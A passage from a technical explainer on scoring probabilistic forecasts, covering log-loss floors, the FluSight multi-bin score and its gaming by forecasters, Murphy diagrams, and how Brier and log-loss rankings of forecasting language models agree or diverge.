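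The older network, AlexNet, had a robustness metric of 0.603 on the same signs with a floor of 0.005. DenseNet's metric was about 0.17 lower at that floor, but raising the floor to 0.05 for DenseNet alone would make it appear better than AlexNet, so a published −2/3 mean can't be interpreted without its floor.

### Which floors evaluators use

There is no agreed minimum for the probabilities used in scoring. Ye and colleagues use 10^−3, both for the log-loss and for a measure that compares a model's log score with the betting market's. When they select questions, they use a minimum of 10^−6 for the market's probabilities. The log-loss function in the Python library scikit-learn long used 10^−15 by default, then switched to the rounding error of the number format. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, doesn't let the logarithm fall below −100 in its standard loss for yes/no outputs.

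| Where | Floor | Penalty for a stated zero |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet and AlexNet tests, main results | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| Ye and colleagues | 10^−3 | 6.9 |
| scikit-learn, double precision | about 2 × 10^−16 | 36 |
| PyTorch, yes/no loss | about 4 × 10^−44 | 100 |

The choice of floor affects any average log-loss that includes forecasts of zero for what occurred. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the research transcripts of a larger one, and its log-loss on new events fell from 2.74 to 1.89. Every 1% of forecasts that hit the floor adds 0.069 to the average, and would add 0.138 with a floor of 10^−6. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the floor, unless the model hit it equally often before and after fine-tuning. The Brier score, which needs no floor, also fell, from 0.924 to 0.749 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the improvement itself is not in doubt.

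They also replaced any answer their software could not read with equal probabilities for all the options. On a question with five options, the penalty for this is 1.6, against 6.9 for a readable answer that omits the winning option. Up to 19% of one model's answers were unreadable, so the rule for them can matter as much as the floor.

A floor also changes which forecast has the best expected score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, note that a log score cut off at a minimum is no longer proper. On a yes/no question with a floor of 10^−3, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.1% expects a log-loss of 0.0079 if she says so and 0.0069 if she says zero. Stating zero gives her a lower expected loss whenever her belief is below about 0.27%, which is the floor multiplied by e. A floor meant to tolerate occasional zeros therefore encourages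 more of them, though the gain from stating zero is tiny.

If an evaluator raises every probability below 0.1% to 0.1%, a forecaster can gain by claiming certainty. On yes/no questions, the evaluator can easily remove this incentive by also lowering every probability above 99.9% to 99.9%. All forecasts below the floor then get the same score, and no forecast has a better expected score than an honest one.

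### The influenza forecasting challenge

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) struggled with these choices in public. Since the 2013–14 season it has run an influenza forecasting challenge, later known as FluSight. Teams predicted when the season would begin, when it would peak and how high the peak would be. They also predicted the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. For each target, a team spread its probability over all the bins.

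With so many bins, teams risked giving zero probability to the correct one. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) describes an early version of the rules for scoring flu forecasts, which softened the log score in two ways. A team's score was the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the correct bin and the bins on either side. If it gave 10%, 30% and 20% to weeks 19, 20 and 21 and the peak came in week 20, it scored ln(0.6), or −0.51. If the total was zero, which made the logarithm undefined, the team scored −10, as did teams that submitted late.

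Taken literally, that rule would have given a team that assigned the outcome a one-in-a-million chance a score of −13.8, worse than that of a team that gave it no chance at all. Bracher and colleagues describe the score in later guidance, for the 2019–20 season, as truncated at −10, which removes this problem. A limit of −10 is equivalent to a minimum probability of about 4.5 × 10^−5.

The credit for neighbouring bins caused more trouble. By the 2018–19 season the organisers were counting five bins (half a percentage point) on each side for illness levels and one week on each side for timing. They wanted to measure accuracy that mattered in practice, and an exact match meant little because the CDC often revised its illness figures afterwards. Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, showed how this credit distorted forecasters'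 incentives.

He argues that the multi-bin score equals the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. Blurring replaces each bin's probability with the average over the bin and its neighbours. The ordinary log score is proper, so a forecaster does best when the blurred version matches her beliefs. The multi-bin score therefore rewards her for submitting a forecast sharper than her beliefs, because the blurring will spread it out.

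In the simplest example, a forecaster is sure that the peak will come in week 3, 4 or 5 and considers all three equally likely. If she reports this honestly, her expected score is −0.27. If she claims to be certain of week 4, she scores a perfect 0 whichever of the three weeks the peak comes in.

In a more extreme example, she gives 60% to week 2, 20% to week 3, and the remaining 20% to weeks 4 to 6. Her best report puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2, which she considers most likely. This raises her expected score from −0.42 to −0.26. Under the ordinary log score, the same report would have a 60% chance of an infinite penalty from week 2 alone.

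Bracher then applied the trick to forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. The doctored versions scored better on all seven targets. For illness levels one week ahead, the average score rose from −0.30 to −0.19. Many of the doctored forecasts had rows of spikes separated by gaps, which he thought public health experts were unlikely to find useful. He strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but teams commonly tune their models to the official metric, and that could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

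The multi-bin score was last used in the 2018–19 season. During the COVID-19 pandemic, expected deaths varied so much between places and weeks that nobody could choose sensible bins in advance, so the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the CDC, asked teams for 23 quantiles instead. A quantile is the value that the forecaster expects the outcome to stay below with a given probability, here from 1% to 99%. Teams never state how likely the most extreme outcomes are, so they cannot give any of them zero probability.

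Quantiles need another score. Bracher and colleagues explain the weighted interval score, which the Hub adopted. Pairs of quantiles form intervals, such as the range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. For an interval that should miss with probability α, the penalty is

width of the interval + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

The final score is a weighted average of these penalties for 11 intervals and of the distance between the outcome and the median forecast. Each interval usually has weight α/2, which cancels the 2/α. If the outcome is far outside every interval, each further death therefore adds one point to the score. The score is proper, needs no floor, and grows steadily with the size of the miss, whereas the log score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome.

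The log score and the weighted interval score can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from what they predicted. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast has a mean of 60 cases and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The log score ranks the first forecast higher (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score ranks the second higher (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer to the outcome. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, the second would have been more useful, because a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds instead of 118.

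They also rescored 26 models from the 2016–17 influenza season. The same three models ranked best on every score. Two models did fairly well on the interval scores but exceptionally badly on the log score, because their central forecasts were accurate but they gave too little probability to outcomes far from those forecasts.

FluSight switched to quantiles and the weighted interval score when it began forecasting hospital admissions in the 2021–22 season. Bracher and colleagues thought the log score might still be the better choice where a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

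## Why can two honest metrics rank the same models differently?

Suppose two new models forecast the same ten yes/no questions. Model A assigns a probability of 95% to the actual outcome on nine questions and 3% on the tenth. Model B assigns it 65% on all ten.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Log-loss (lower is better) | Robustness metric (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.096 | 0.397 | 0.36 |
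| Model A, with 1% instead of 3% on the tenth | 0.100 | 0.507 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 0.123 | 0.431 | 0.65 |

A beats B on the Brier score and the log-loss, but B wins easily on the robustness metric. On the question A got badly wrong, it gave the true outcome a probability of 3%. If it had given 1%, its Brier score would hardly have changed, but its log-loss would have been worse than B's. The log-loss ranking switches at about 2.1%.

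The proper rule with the same power as the robustness metric, −2/3, also ranks B first, so the metric's impropriety isn't needed to explain its ranking. If a 50% forecast has a penalty of 1, B's penalty is 0.84 and A's is 0.94, even with the miss at 3%. So strictly proper rules can disagree about two models, although each rewards honesty.

Two proper scoring rules can rank the same models differently because propriety only guarantees that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Real models miss the true probabilities in different ways, and proper rules differ in how heavily they penalise each kind of miss.

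### Every proper score adds up the costs of decisions

A market trader has £100 of stock that rain would ruin, and she can hire a cover for £10 a day. If the chance of rain is q, going without the cover costs her £100 × q on average, so she should hire it whenever q is above a threshold of 10%. In general, if protection costs a fraction c of the loss it prevents, the threshold is c, which meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio.

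Suppose she takes the forecast at face value. If she hires the cover and the day stays dry, she wastes £10. If she doesn't hire it and it rains, she loses £100, but she would have paid £10 for the cover even with perfect foresight, so the mistake costs her £90. As fractions of the stock's value, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c.

These two penalties define a scoring rule for a single threshold c. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of c the forecast falls. At c = 50%, both mistakes receive the same penalty, and the rule reduces to counting wrong calls.

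All proper scores for yes/no questions are weighted sums of these single-threshold rules. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) traces the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and credits the most general version to Mark Schervish in 1989. The argument is short for smooth scores.

1. Let f(p) be the penalty for stating p when the event happens, and g(p) the penalty when it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is q f(p) + (1 − q) g(p).
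2. Under a proper rule the best report is p = q, so the slope there must be zero: q f′(q) + (1 − q) g′(q) = 0.
3. It follows that −f′(q)/(1 − q) and g′(q)/q are the same number. Call it w(q). It cannot be negative, or an honest report would no longer be the best one.
4. Adding up the slopes, and letting a perfect forecast score zero, gives

penalty if the event happens = ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc

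penalty if it doesn't = ∫ from 0 to p of c w(c) dc.

The first line adds up the penalty for a miss, 1 − c, over every threshold above the stated probability, where users did nothing. The second adds up the penalty for a false alarm, c, over every threshold below it, where users took unnecessary precautions. Proper rules differ only in the threshold weight, the function w.

- For the Brier score the weight is constant. A weight of 1 gives half the Brier score and a weight of 2 gives it exactly.
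- For the log-loss it is 1/(c(1 − c)).
- For the proper power rules it is c^(r−1) + (1 − c)^(r−1), which reduces to the other two at r = 1 and r = 0.

The table shows each weight as a multiple of the same rule's weight at 50%.

| Threshold | Brier score | Log-loss | Proper −2/3 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 339 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 15,700 |

The weights explain the ten-question example. Suppose the models were forecasting rain and all ten days were wet. With either model, a trader with a threshold below 3% would have covered her stock every day, and one with a threshold above 95% would never have covered it. The models lead to different decisions only for thresholds between 3% and 95%. The last two columns show how much each band of thresholds contributes to the gap in each score.

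| Threshold | Wet days without cover, using A | Using B | Gap in Brier score | Gap in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% (only if A's miss was at 1%) | 1 | 0 | B better by 0.004 | B better by 0.110 |
| 3% to 65% | 1 | 0 | B better by 0.082 | B better by 0.308 |
| 65% to 95% | 1 | 10 | A better by 0.108 | A better by 0.342 |

With A's miss at 3%, the band above 65% outweighs the band below it under both rules, so A wins. Moving the miss to 1% adds traders with thresholds between 1% and 3%. They cover a fiftieth of the scale and barely affect the Brier score, but under the log-loss they count almost a third as much as the whole band from 65% to 95%, which is enough to put B ahead.

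### The beta family

The threshold weight can also be a starting point, with the score built from it. Buja and colleagues propose a family with two adjustable numbers:

w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

The beta family is named after the beta distribution, which has the same shape as the family's weighting of thresholds. When α and β are equal, the family ranges from rules that concentrate on extreme thresholds to one that puts all its weight on 50%.

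| α = β | Rule | Penalty for a 1% forecast, in 50% forecasts | Penalty for a 0% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | "Boosting loss" | 9.9 | infinite |
| 0 | Log-loss | 6.6 | infinite |
| 1/2 | Unnamed | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | Brier score | 3.9 | 4 |
| 2 | Unnamed | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| towards infinity | Share of wrong calls | 2 | 2 |

(Each penalty is for an event that happened. The last row counts a 50% forecast as half a wrong call.)

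Buja and colleagues derived the boosting loss from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. The penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite when α is zero or negative and finite when it is positive, so the log-loss, with α = 0, is the borderline case. The rule with α = β = 1/2 penalises very low probabilities more than the Brier score does, but its penalty for a forecast of zero is only 5.5 times that for a coin-flip forecast, so the evaluator needs no floor. Buja and colleagues reported in 2005 that nobody had proposed values below −1/2. Close to zero, the proper −2/3 rule has the same shape as a beta weight with α = −2/3, so it penalises very low probabilities more than any rule on their list.

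They used the family mainly to tailor scores to particular decisions. A doctor who considers a missed disease three times as bad as a false alarm should act once its probability reaches 25%, so the score for her model could concentrate its weight there. The weight has mean α/(α + β) and narrows as α + β grows, so α = 1 and β = 3 give a broad weight with a mean of 25%. They preferred some spread to a single threshold because people rarely know exactly how much worse one error is than the other. They also expected tailoring to help simple models most. A linear model that can't fit the whole probability scale has to be wrong somewhere, and fitting it with the log-loss favours accuracy at both extremes, which can leave it poor at both.

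In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used members of the family as rewards for training a language model to forecast news events. One (α = 2, β = 8) emphasises low probabilities, and another (α = β = 8) emphasises those near 50%. They also trained versions on the Brier score and the log-loss, and each of these two came out ahead on the metric it was trained on.

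With a lopsided weight, unlike with the Brier score or the log-loss, the penalty can depend on which answer counts as the event. With α = 2 and β = 8, the ten wet days give Model A a penalty of 0.077 and Model B one of 0.0004. If every question is rephrased as "Will it stay dry?", A's forecasts become 5% nine times and 97% once, and B's become 35% every time. The forecasts contain the same information, but the ranking reverses, with a penalty of 0.022 for A and 0.148 for B. An evaluator who uses a lopsided weight therefore has to choose the event deliberately. With news questions, the choice can easily be accidental, because "yes" and "no" often depend on how somebody phrased the headline.

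Within this family, the ranking can also change more than once as the weight moves towards the extremes. In the original ten-question example, B wins with α = β = 8 (0.034 against 0.050), A wins on the Brier score and the log-loss, and B wins again on the proper −2/3 rule.

### Murphy curves, and when all proper scores agree

An evaluator can plot the average cost at every threshold instead of choosing weights. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proposed this plot in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* and named it the Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. Each forecaster gets one curve, and lower is better. With costs doubled, the area under the curve is the Brier score, and the curve's height at the 50% threshold is the share of wrong calls. Every other proper score is an area under the same curve with the thresholds weighted differently.

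If one model's curve is no higher than another's at any threshold, no proper score can rank it lower, because its weighted area can't be larger whatever the weights. Ehm and colleagues call this dominance. If the curves cross, an evaluator can get either ranking by choosing a proper score that puts most of its weight where the favoured model's curve is lower. Checking for dominance takes a finite number of steps, even though there are infinitely many thresholds, because each curve is a straight line between neighbouring stated probabilities.

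The three rain forecasters from the second section illustrate both cases: the one who always said 30%, the honest one with the instrument, and the one who exaggerated. The table gives the average penalty per day, without doubling.

| Threshold | Always 30% | 60% or 10% | 90% or 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 80% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.140 |

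The honest forecaster is never worse than either rival at any threshold, so she beats both under every strictly proper score. The curves for the exaggerating forecaster and the one who says 30% every day cross at 10% and 60%. A trader with a threshold between those values does better with the exaggerator, because the instrument identifies the risky days. Outside that range the exaggeration misleads the trader, who would do better with the constant forecaster. This is why the Brier score ranked the exaggerator above the constant forecaster, and the log-loss, which gives more weight to the outer thresholds, ranked her below. In Murphy's split of the Brier score, the area between these two curves from 10% to 60% is the exaggerator's resolution, and the area outside that range is her reliability penalty.

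Crossings like this occur in real forecasts. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared agencies that forecast whether the Sun would produce a flare of class C1.0 or stronger the next day. Their test covered 577 days in 2016 and 2017, and such flares occurred on 30% of them.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.449 |
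| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.515 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | infinite |
| MCSTAT (Trinity College Dublin) | 0.193 | 0.587 |

NOAA's forecast dominates ASSA's, so everyone should prefer it, whatever their costs. ASSA and MCSTAT rank in opposite orders in the two columns. Their curves show that MCSTAT has the lower cost for thresholds up to about 30%, and ASSA has it above 50%. A satellite operator with a cheap precaution would want MCSTAT, and one whose only option was an expensive shutdown would want ASSA. ASSA's infinite log-loss means that on at least one day it gave no chance to what happened, which doesn't show either operator which model to use.

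For the stronger M1.0 flares, which occurred on only 3.5% of 431 days, the gap was wider. One agency, NICT, issued only forecasts of 0% or 100%. It had by far the best Brier score of 17 forecasts and the lowest cost at most thresholds, but its log-loss was infinite. Evaluators who ranked by log-loss alone would have rejected the forecast that most users with middling thresholds should have followed.

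Two cautions apply to such comparisons. Curves from a few hundred days are noisy, and a small crossing may be luck, which is why Dimitriadis and colleagues draw confidence bands around them. And the curves assume that users take the stated probabilities at face value. MCSTAT's main fault was poor calibration. If a user corrected each agency's probabilities to match the observed frequencies, MCSTAT's Brier score would fall to 0.159 and ASSA's only to 0.176, and the ranking would flip. (The correction uses hindsight, so both figures are flattering.)

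### Calibrated models can swap places too

Rankings can also reverse when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, as in an example from Dimitriadis and colleagues. The true chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The first forecaster states the exact chance when it is below 25% or above 75%, and says 50% otherwise. The second states the exact chance when it is between 25% and 75%, and says 12.5% below that range and 87.5% above it. The table gives each forecaster's expected extra penalty compared with someone who always states the exact chance, again in multiples of the penalty for a 50% forecast.

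| Rule | Precise at the extremes | Precise in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Log-loss | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Proper −2/3 rule | 0.013 | 0.024 |

The Brier score and the log-loss favour the forecaster who is precise in the middle, while the proper −2/3 rule favours the other. Neither forecaster is overconfident or makes up probabilities. The rankings differ because the forecasters have different information and the rules weight it differently.

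Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the Murphy curves of two calibrated forecasters cross exactly as often as their ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of events a forecaster catches against the share of non-events that set off a false alarm, as the alarm threshold falls. People who evaluate classifiers routinely draw these curves, so they have a quick test. If both models are calibrated and one ROC curve lies above the other throughout, all proper scores rank them the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues also prove that a calibrated forecaster always dominates a less sharp calibrated one, under a precise definition of sharpness. Neither of the two forecasters above is sharper than the other by that definition.

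### Which errors each score forgives

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, asked which of two equally large errors each score prefers. He included the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which rewards the forecaster with

(probability given to what happened) / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. One forecaster says 90% and another says 50%, so both are off by 20 points. The table shows the extra penalty each should expect.

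| Rule | Says 90% | Says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log-loss | 0.154 | 0.082 |
| Spherical score | 0.033 | 0.054 |

Machete proves that this pattern holds for every true chance other than 50%, as long as both forecasts are strictly between 0% and 100%. The less certain forecast scores better under log-loss, the more certain one scores better under the spherical score, and the two tie under the Brier score.

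The threshold weights give the reason. When the truth is q and the forecast is p, users with thresholds between the two make the wrong decision, and the expected extra penalty is

∫ between q and p of |c − q| × w(c) dc.

If two forecasts miss q by the same amount in opposite directions, only w can make their penalties differ. Log-loss has more weight near 0% and 100%, so it penalises the forecast nearer an extreme more. The Brier score has constant weight, so it penalises both equally. The spherical score has weight 1/(c² + (1 − c)²)^(3/2), which falls from 2.8 at 50% to 1 at 0% and 100%, so it penalises the forecast nearer 50% more.

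When two forecasts miss the truth by different amounts, the Brier score and the log-loss can rank them in opposite orders. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 88% is closer than one of 50% and gets the better expected Brier score, but its expected log-loss is worse (0.115 above the minimum, against 0.082). Machete proves that there is always a range in which the bolder forecast is nearer the truth but gets the worse log-loss. In this example, the range runs from about 86% to 90%. When both forecasts are too cautious, both metrics give the better score to the one nearer the truth, so the log-loss doesn't reward vagueness for its own sake.

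Machete concludes from this that choosing a score "amounts to deciding preferred departures" from the truth. He suggests the log-loss for drought forecasts, because water companies that underestimate the risk may not save enough water. He suggests the spherical score for forecasts of extreme inflation, because exaggerated warnings could start a rush to spend.

The drought advice holds up better than the inflation advice. Suppose a yes/no event has a true chance of 2%. Compared with forecasting 2%, forecasting 1% adds about twice as much expected log-loss as forecasting 3%. Under the spherical score, forecasting 3% adds only about 4% more expected loss than forecasting 1%, because the score's weight is almost flat near zero. Strongly discouraging false alarms about rare events would require a rule with much steeper weights.

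When the forecast is a whole distribution, *equal errors* can also mean two forecasts with the right centre whose spreads are wrong by the same factor, one too wide and the other too narrow. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares such forecasts of a number, such as next week's deaths. The comparison includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which sums the Brier scores of all questions of the form "Will the number be at most x?". For a bell curve whose spread is double or half the true one, the extra penalties are as follows.

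| Rule | Spread twice too wide | Spread half as wide as it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.318 | 0.807 |
| Quadratic score (Brier's rule for densities) | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |

The CRPS favours the overconfident forecast, the quadratic score favours the vague one, and the spherical score treats the two alike. The quadratic score's nearest relative, the Brier score, is indifferent between overconfidence and vagueness. Buchweitz and colleagues note that Machete worked in a different setting and reached different conclusions. The results are compatible because Machete adds and subtracts the same amount of probability, whereas Buchweitz and colleagues multiply and divide the spread by the same factor, and a curve squeezed to half its width is further from the original in probability density than one stretched to twice its width.

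The CRPS result follows from rescaling. Comparing a spread of 2 with a true spread of 1 gives the same picture as comparing 1 with 1/2, stretched to twice the width. The CRPS measures an area whose height stays the same when the picture stretches, so the area doubles. The quadratic score uses densities, which get lower as they get wider, so its penalty halves. Whether the log-loss favours too much spread or too little depends on the family of distributions. It favours too much for bell curves and most of the other families examined, though not all.

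They found the same tendency in ten leading forecasters from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. On average, the four with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher under the log-loss than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. The Hub collected only quantiles, so they had to construct densities from them before computing the log-loss, and their method could affect how heavily the log-loss penalises outcomes in the tails. The direction of the shifts still matches the theory.

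Their results also qualify the idea that proper scores leave no room for hedging. Suppose a forecaster knows the current spread but suspects that it may change by some unknown factor, up or down. If she has to submit a bell curve, she can expect a better log-loss by making it wider than her best estimate. The wider curve is honest because uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. Yes/no questions don't have this problem. A forecaster who thinks the chance is either 60% or 80%, and considers them equally likely, should say 70% under every proper score.

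### What a ranking assumes about its users

Threshold weights describe an imaginary group of users. The weight at c is the total loss that users with that threshold are trying to prevent, so one airport can count for as much as many market traders. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while log-loss spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). Log-loss therefore gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% as much total weight as those between 24% and 76%. The Brier score gives the first range less than a fiftieth of the weight of the second.

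Neither assumption is right in general. Log-loss suits a mix of users that includes insurers, dam operators and others who act on tiny risks when the stakes are high, while the Brier score suits users whose thresholds could be anywhere. Dimitriadis and colleagues see no apparent reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to the others in the abstract. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, recommends Murphy diagrams partly because readers can use them to check whether a claim that one forecaster is better holds under their own preferences.

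With three or more possible outcomes, the assumption is harder to inspect. Jordan notes that results in convex analysis suggest it may be impossible to list all the basic rules from which such scores are built, so no single curve is enough to show the assumption. Evaluators can still split the forecast into one yes/no question per outcome and plot each one.

Over the ten wet days, the trader who pays £10 to protect £100 of stock would lose an average of £9 a day by following Model A instead of Model B, because A leaves her uncovered on one of those days. If the cover cost £80, her threshold would be 80%, and she would lose an average of £18 a day by following B instead of A. Ranking A first because of its Brier score assumes that traders facing the £80 price have as much stock at risk as traders facing the £10 price.

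## How often do the rankings disagree in published comparisons?

The log-loss and the Brier score seldom disagree about the order of models in published results that report both, and the disagreements are mostly between models that are close to a tie. The best-controlled evidence comes from Turtel and colleagues, who trained versions of one language model on five proper scoring rules and then graded every version on all five.

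### One model, five training rules

They started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and built 8,041 yes/no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. For each question, the model received summaries of articles from before a cutoff date and answered with a probability. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. The answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions.

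The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and the scoring rule gave each answer a reward. Training then made answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely. The five rules were the log-loss, the Brier score, the spherical score and the previous section's two beta rules, Beta(2,8) for low probabilities and Beta(8,8) for those near 50%. All versions used the same data, starting weights and number of training steps, but the Beta(8,8) version wrote about seven times as much text as the spherical version, so the amount of computing differed.

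Each version answered every test question five times, for a total of 4,825 forecasts per version. The table shows the averages, with the log score's sign reversed to give log-loss. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over ten bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. AUC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

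| Trained on | Log-loss | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | **0.5132** | 0.1653 | **0.0434** | 0.7407 |
| Brier score | 0.5185 | **0.1648** | 0.0568 | **0.7511** |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical score | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| Nothing (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

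For scale, a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a log-loss of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204.

The order is the same on log-loss and Brier score except in the top two places. The Brier-trained version leads by 0.0005 on the Brier score. The log-trained version leads by 0.0053 on log-loss, which corresponds to a geometric accuracy of 59.9% against 59.5%.

Ranked by calibration error, the Brier-trained version drops to fourth, behind the log-trained, Beta(2,8) and spherical versions. It still has the best Brier score because it separates events from non-events better than the others, as its AUC suggests. In Murphy's terms, its extra resolution makes up for its worse reliability.

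Turtel and colleagues also scored the six models on the spherical score and the two beta rules. All five proper rules rank twelve of the fifteen pairs of models the same way. Two of the three disputed pairs are near-ties: the log-trained version against the Brier-trained one, and the spherical version against the Beta(2,8) one.

The remaining disputed pair is the Beta(8,8) version and the original model. The Beta(8,8) version has a clearly better Brier score (0.173 against 0.186), but the original scores slightly better under the Beta(2,8) rule (0.107 against 0.109). This is probably because the Beta(8,8) reward gives almost no weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, so training with it did little to discourage careless forecasts there.

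Training on a rule also didn't guarantee the best score on it. The Brier-trained version scored best on the spherical and Beta(8,8) rules, and the log-trained version scored best on the Beta(2,8) rule. The Beta(8,8)-trained version came fifth of six on its own rule.

### The swap at the top is within the noise

Turtel and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They drew 965 questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, kept all five forecasts for each, and recalculated the Brier difference between two models, repeating this 2,000 times. The log-trained version beats the original model by 0.0207 on the Brier score (95% interval 0.0116 to 0.0304), and the Brier-trained version beats it by 0.0213 (0.0118 to 0.0314). The gains from training are real, but the two intervals almost coincide.

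These intervals compare each trained version only with the original model. Comparing the two trained versions directly might give a narrower interval, since they probably miss many of the same questions, but it would have to be far narrower for a gap of 0.0005 to be meaningful.

The rankings also depend on how forecasts are counted. If each version makes only one forecast per question, the Brier-trained version beats the log-trained one on both log-loss and Brier score, and the Beta(2,8) version, third in the main table, does better than either on both metrics. If the forecast is the median of the five answers, all six models come in the same order on both metrics, with the Brier-trained version first.

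As a more informative check, Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three more times with the log-loss and three more times with the Brier score, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random elements of a run.

| Run | Brier score | Place | Log-loss | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-trained, seed 3 | 0.1635 | 1 | 0.5195 | 4 |
| Log-trained, seed 1 | 0.1638 | 2 | 0.5096 | 1 |
| Log-trained, seed 2 | 0.1644 | 3 | 0.5099 | 2 |
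| Brier-trained, seed 2 | 0.1669 | 4 | 0.5268 | 6 |
| Log-trained, seed 3 | 0.1670 | 5 | 0.5184 | 3 |
| Brier-trained, seed 1 | 0.1682 | 6 | 0.5263 | 5 |

On average the log-trained runs are better on both metrics (0.1651 against 0.1662 on the Brier score, 0.5126 against 0.5242 on the log-loss), so the two metrics now rank the rewards the same way. The Brier scores of runs with the same reward differ by up to 0.0047, nine times the gap in the main table.

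Some of the pattern survives. The log-trained run has the lower log-loss in all nine pairings of a log-trained run with a Brier-trained run. If the reward made no difference, the log-trained runs would take the top three places by chance one time in twenty. The log-trained run is also better calibrated in eight of the nine pairings, but it has the better Brier score in only five, about what chance would give.

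So the choice of reward probably does affect the log-loss and the calibration, but it is still unclear which version has the better Brier score. In the table, Brier score and log-loss order five of the fifteen pairs of runs differently, even though the six runs are very similar. The best run by Brier score is fourth by log-loss.

### Twelve models from different developers

Models from different developers usually differ more in performance, and the metrics then agree much more on how to rank them. Ye and colleagues tested twelve models on 230 events from the betting site Polymarket, with forecasts on several dates per event and four repeats of each. The models were tested in three settings: with no tools, with a searchable archive of dated news, and with the archive plus their own notes from earlier dates.

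They report the Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale and the average difference between the model's log score and the market's. The market's log score is the same for every model, so this difference puts the models in the same order as the log-loss. The next table compares the Brier and log-loss orders. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

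| Comparison | Models | Rank correlation, Brier score and log-loss | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, main table | 6 | 0.94 | 1 of 15 |
| Turtel and colleagues, repeated runs | 6 | 0.43 | 5 of 15 |
| Ye and colleagues, no tools | 12 | 0.97 | 4 of 66 |
| Ye and colleagues, archive | 12 | 0.99 | 1 of 66 |
| Ye and colleagues, archive and notes | 12 | 0.99 | 2 of 66 |

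Seven of the 198 model pairs in Ye and colleagues' results change order between the two metrics. All seven are among the 27 pairs whose Brier scores are within 0.015 of each other, whereas the best and worst models are at least 0.145 apart. The top five models are in the same order on both metrics in every setting.

In four of the seven swaps, the models are nearly tied on at least one metric. With no tools, for example, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have Brier scores of 0.758, 0.759 and 0.762, and the log score reverses their order. The differences are about as large as the variation between repeats, so neither order means much.

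The other three swaps are harder to dismiss and all involve the same two models. In all three settings, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has a slightly better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b but a much worse log score.

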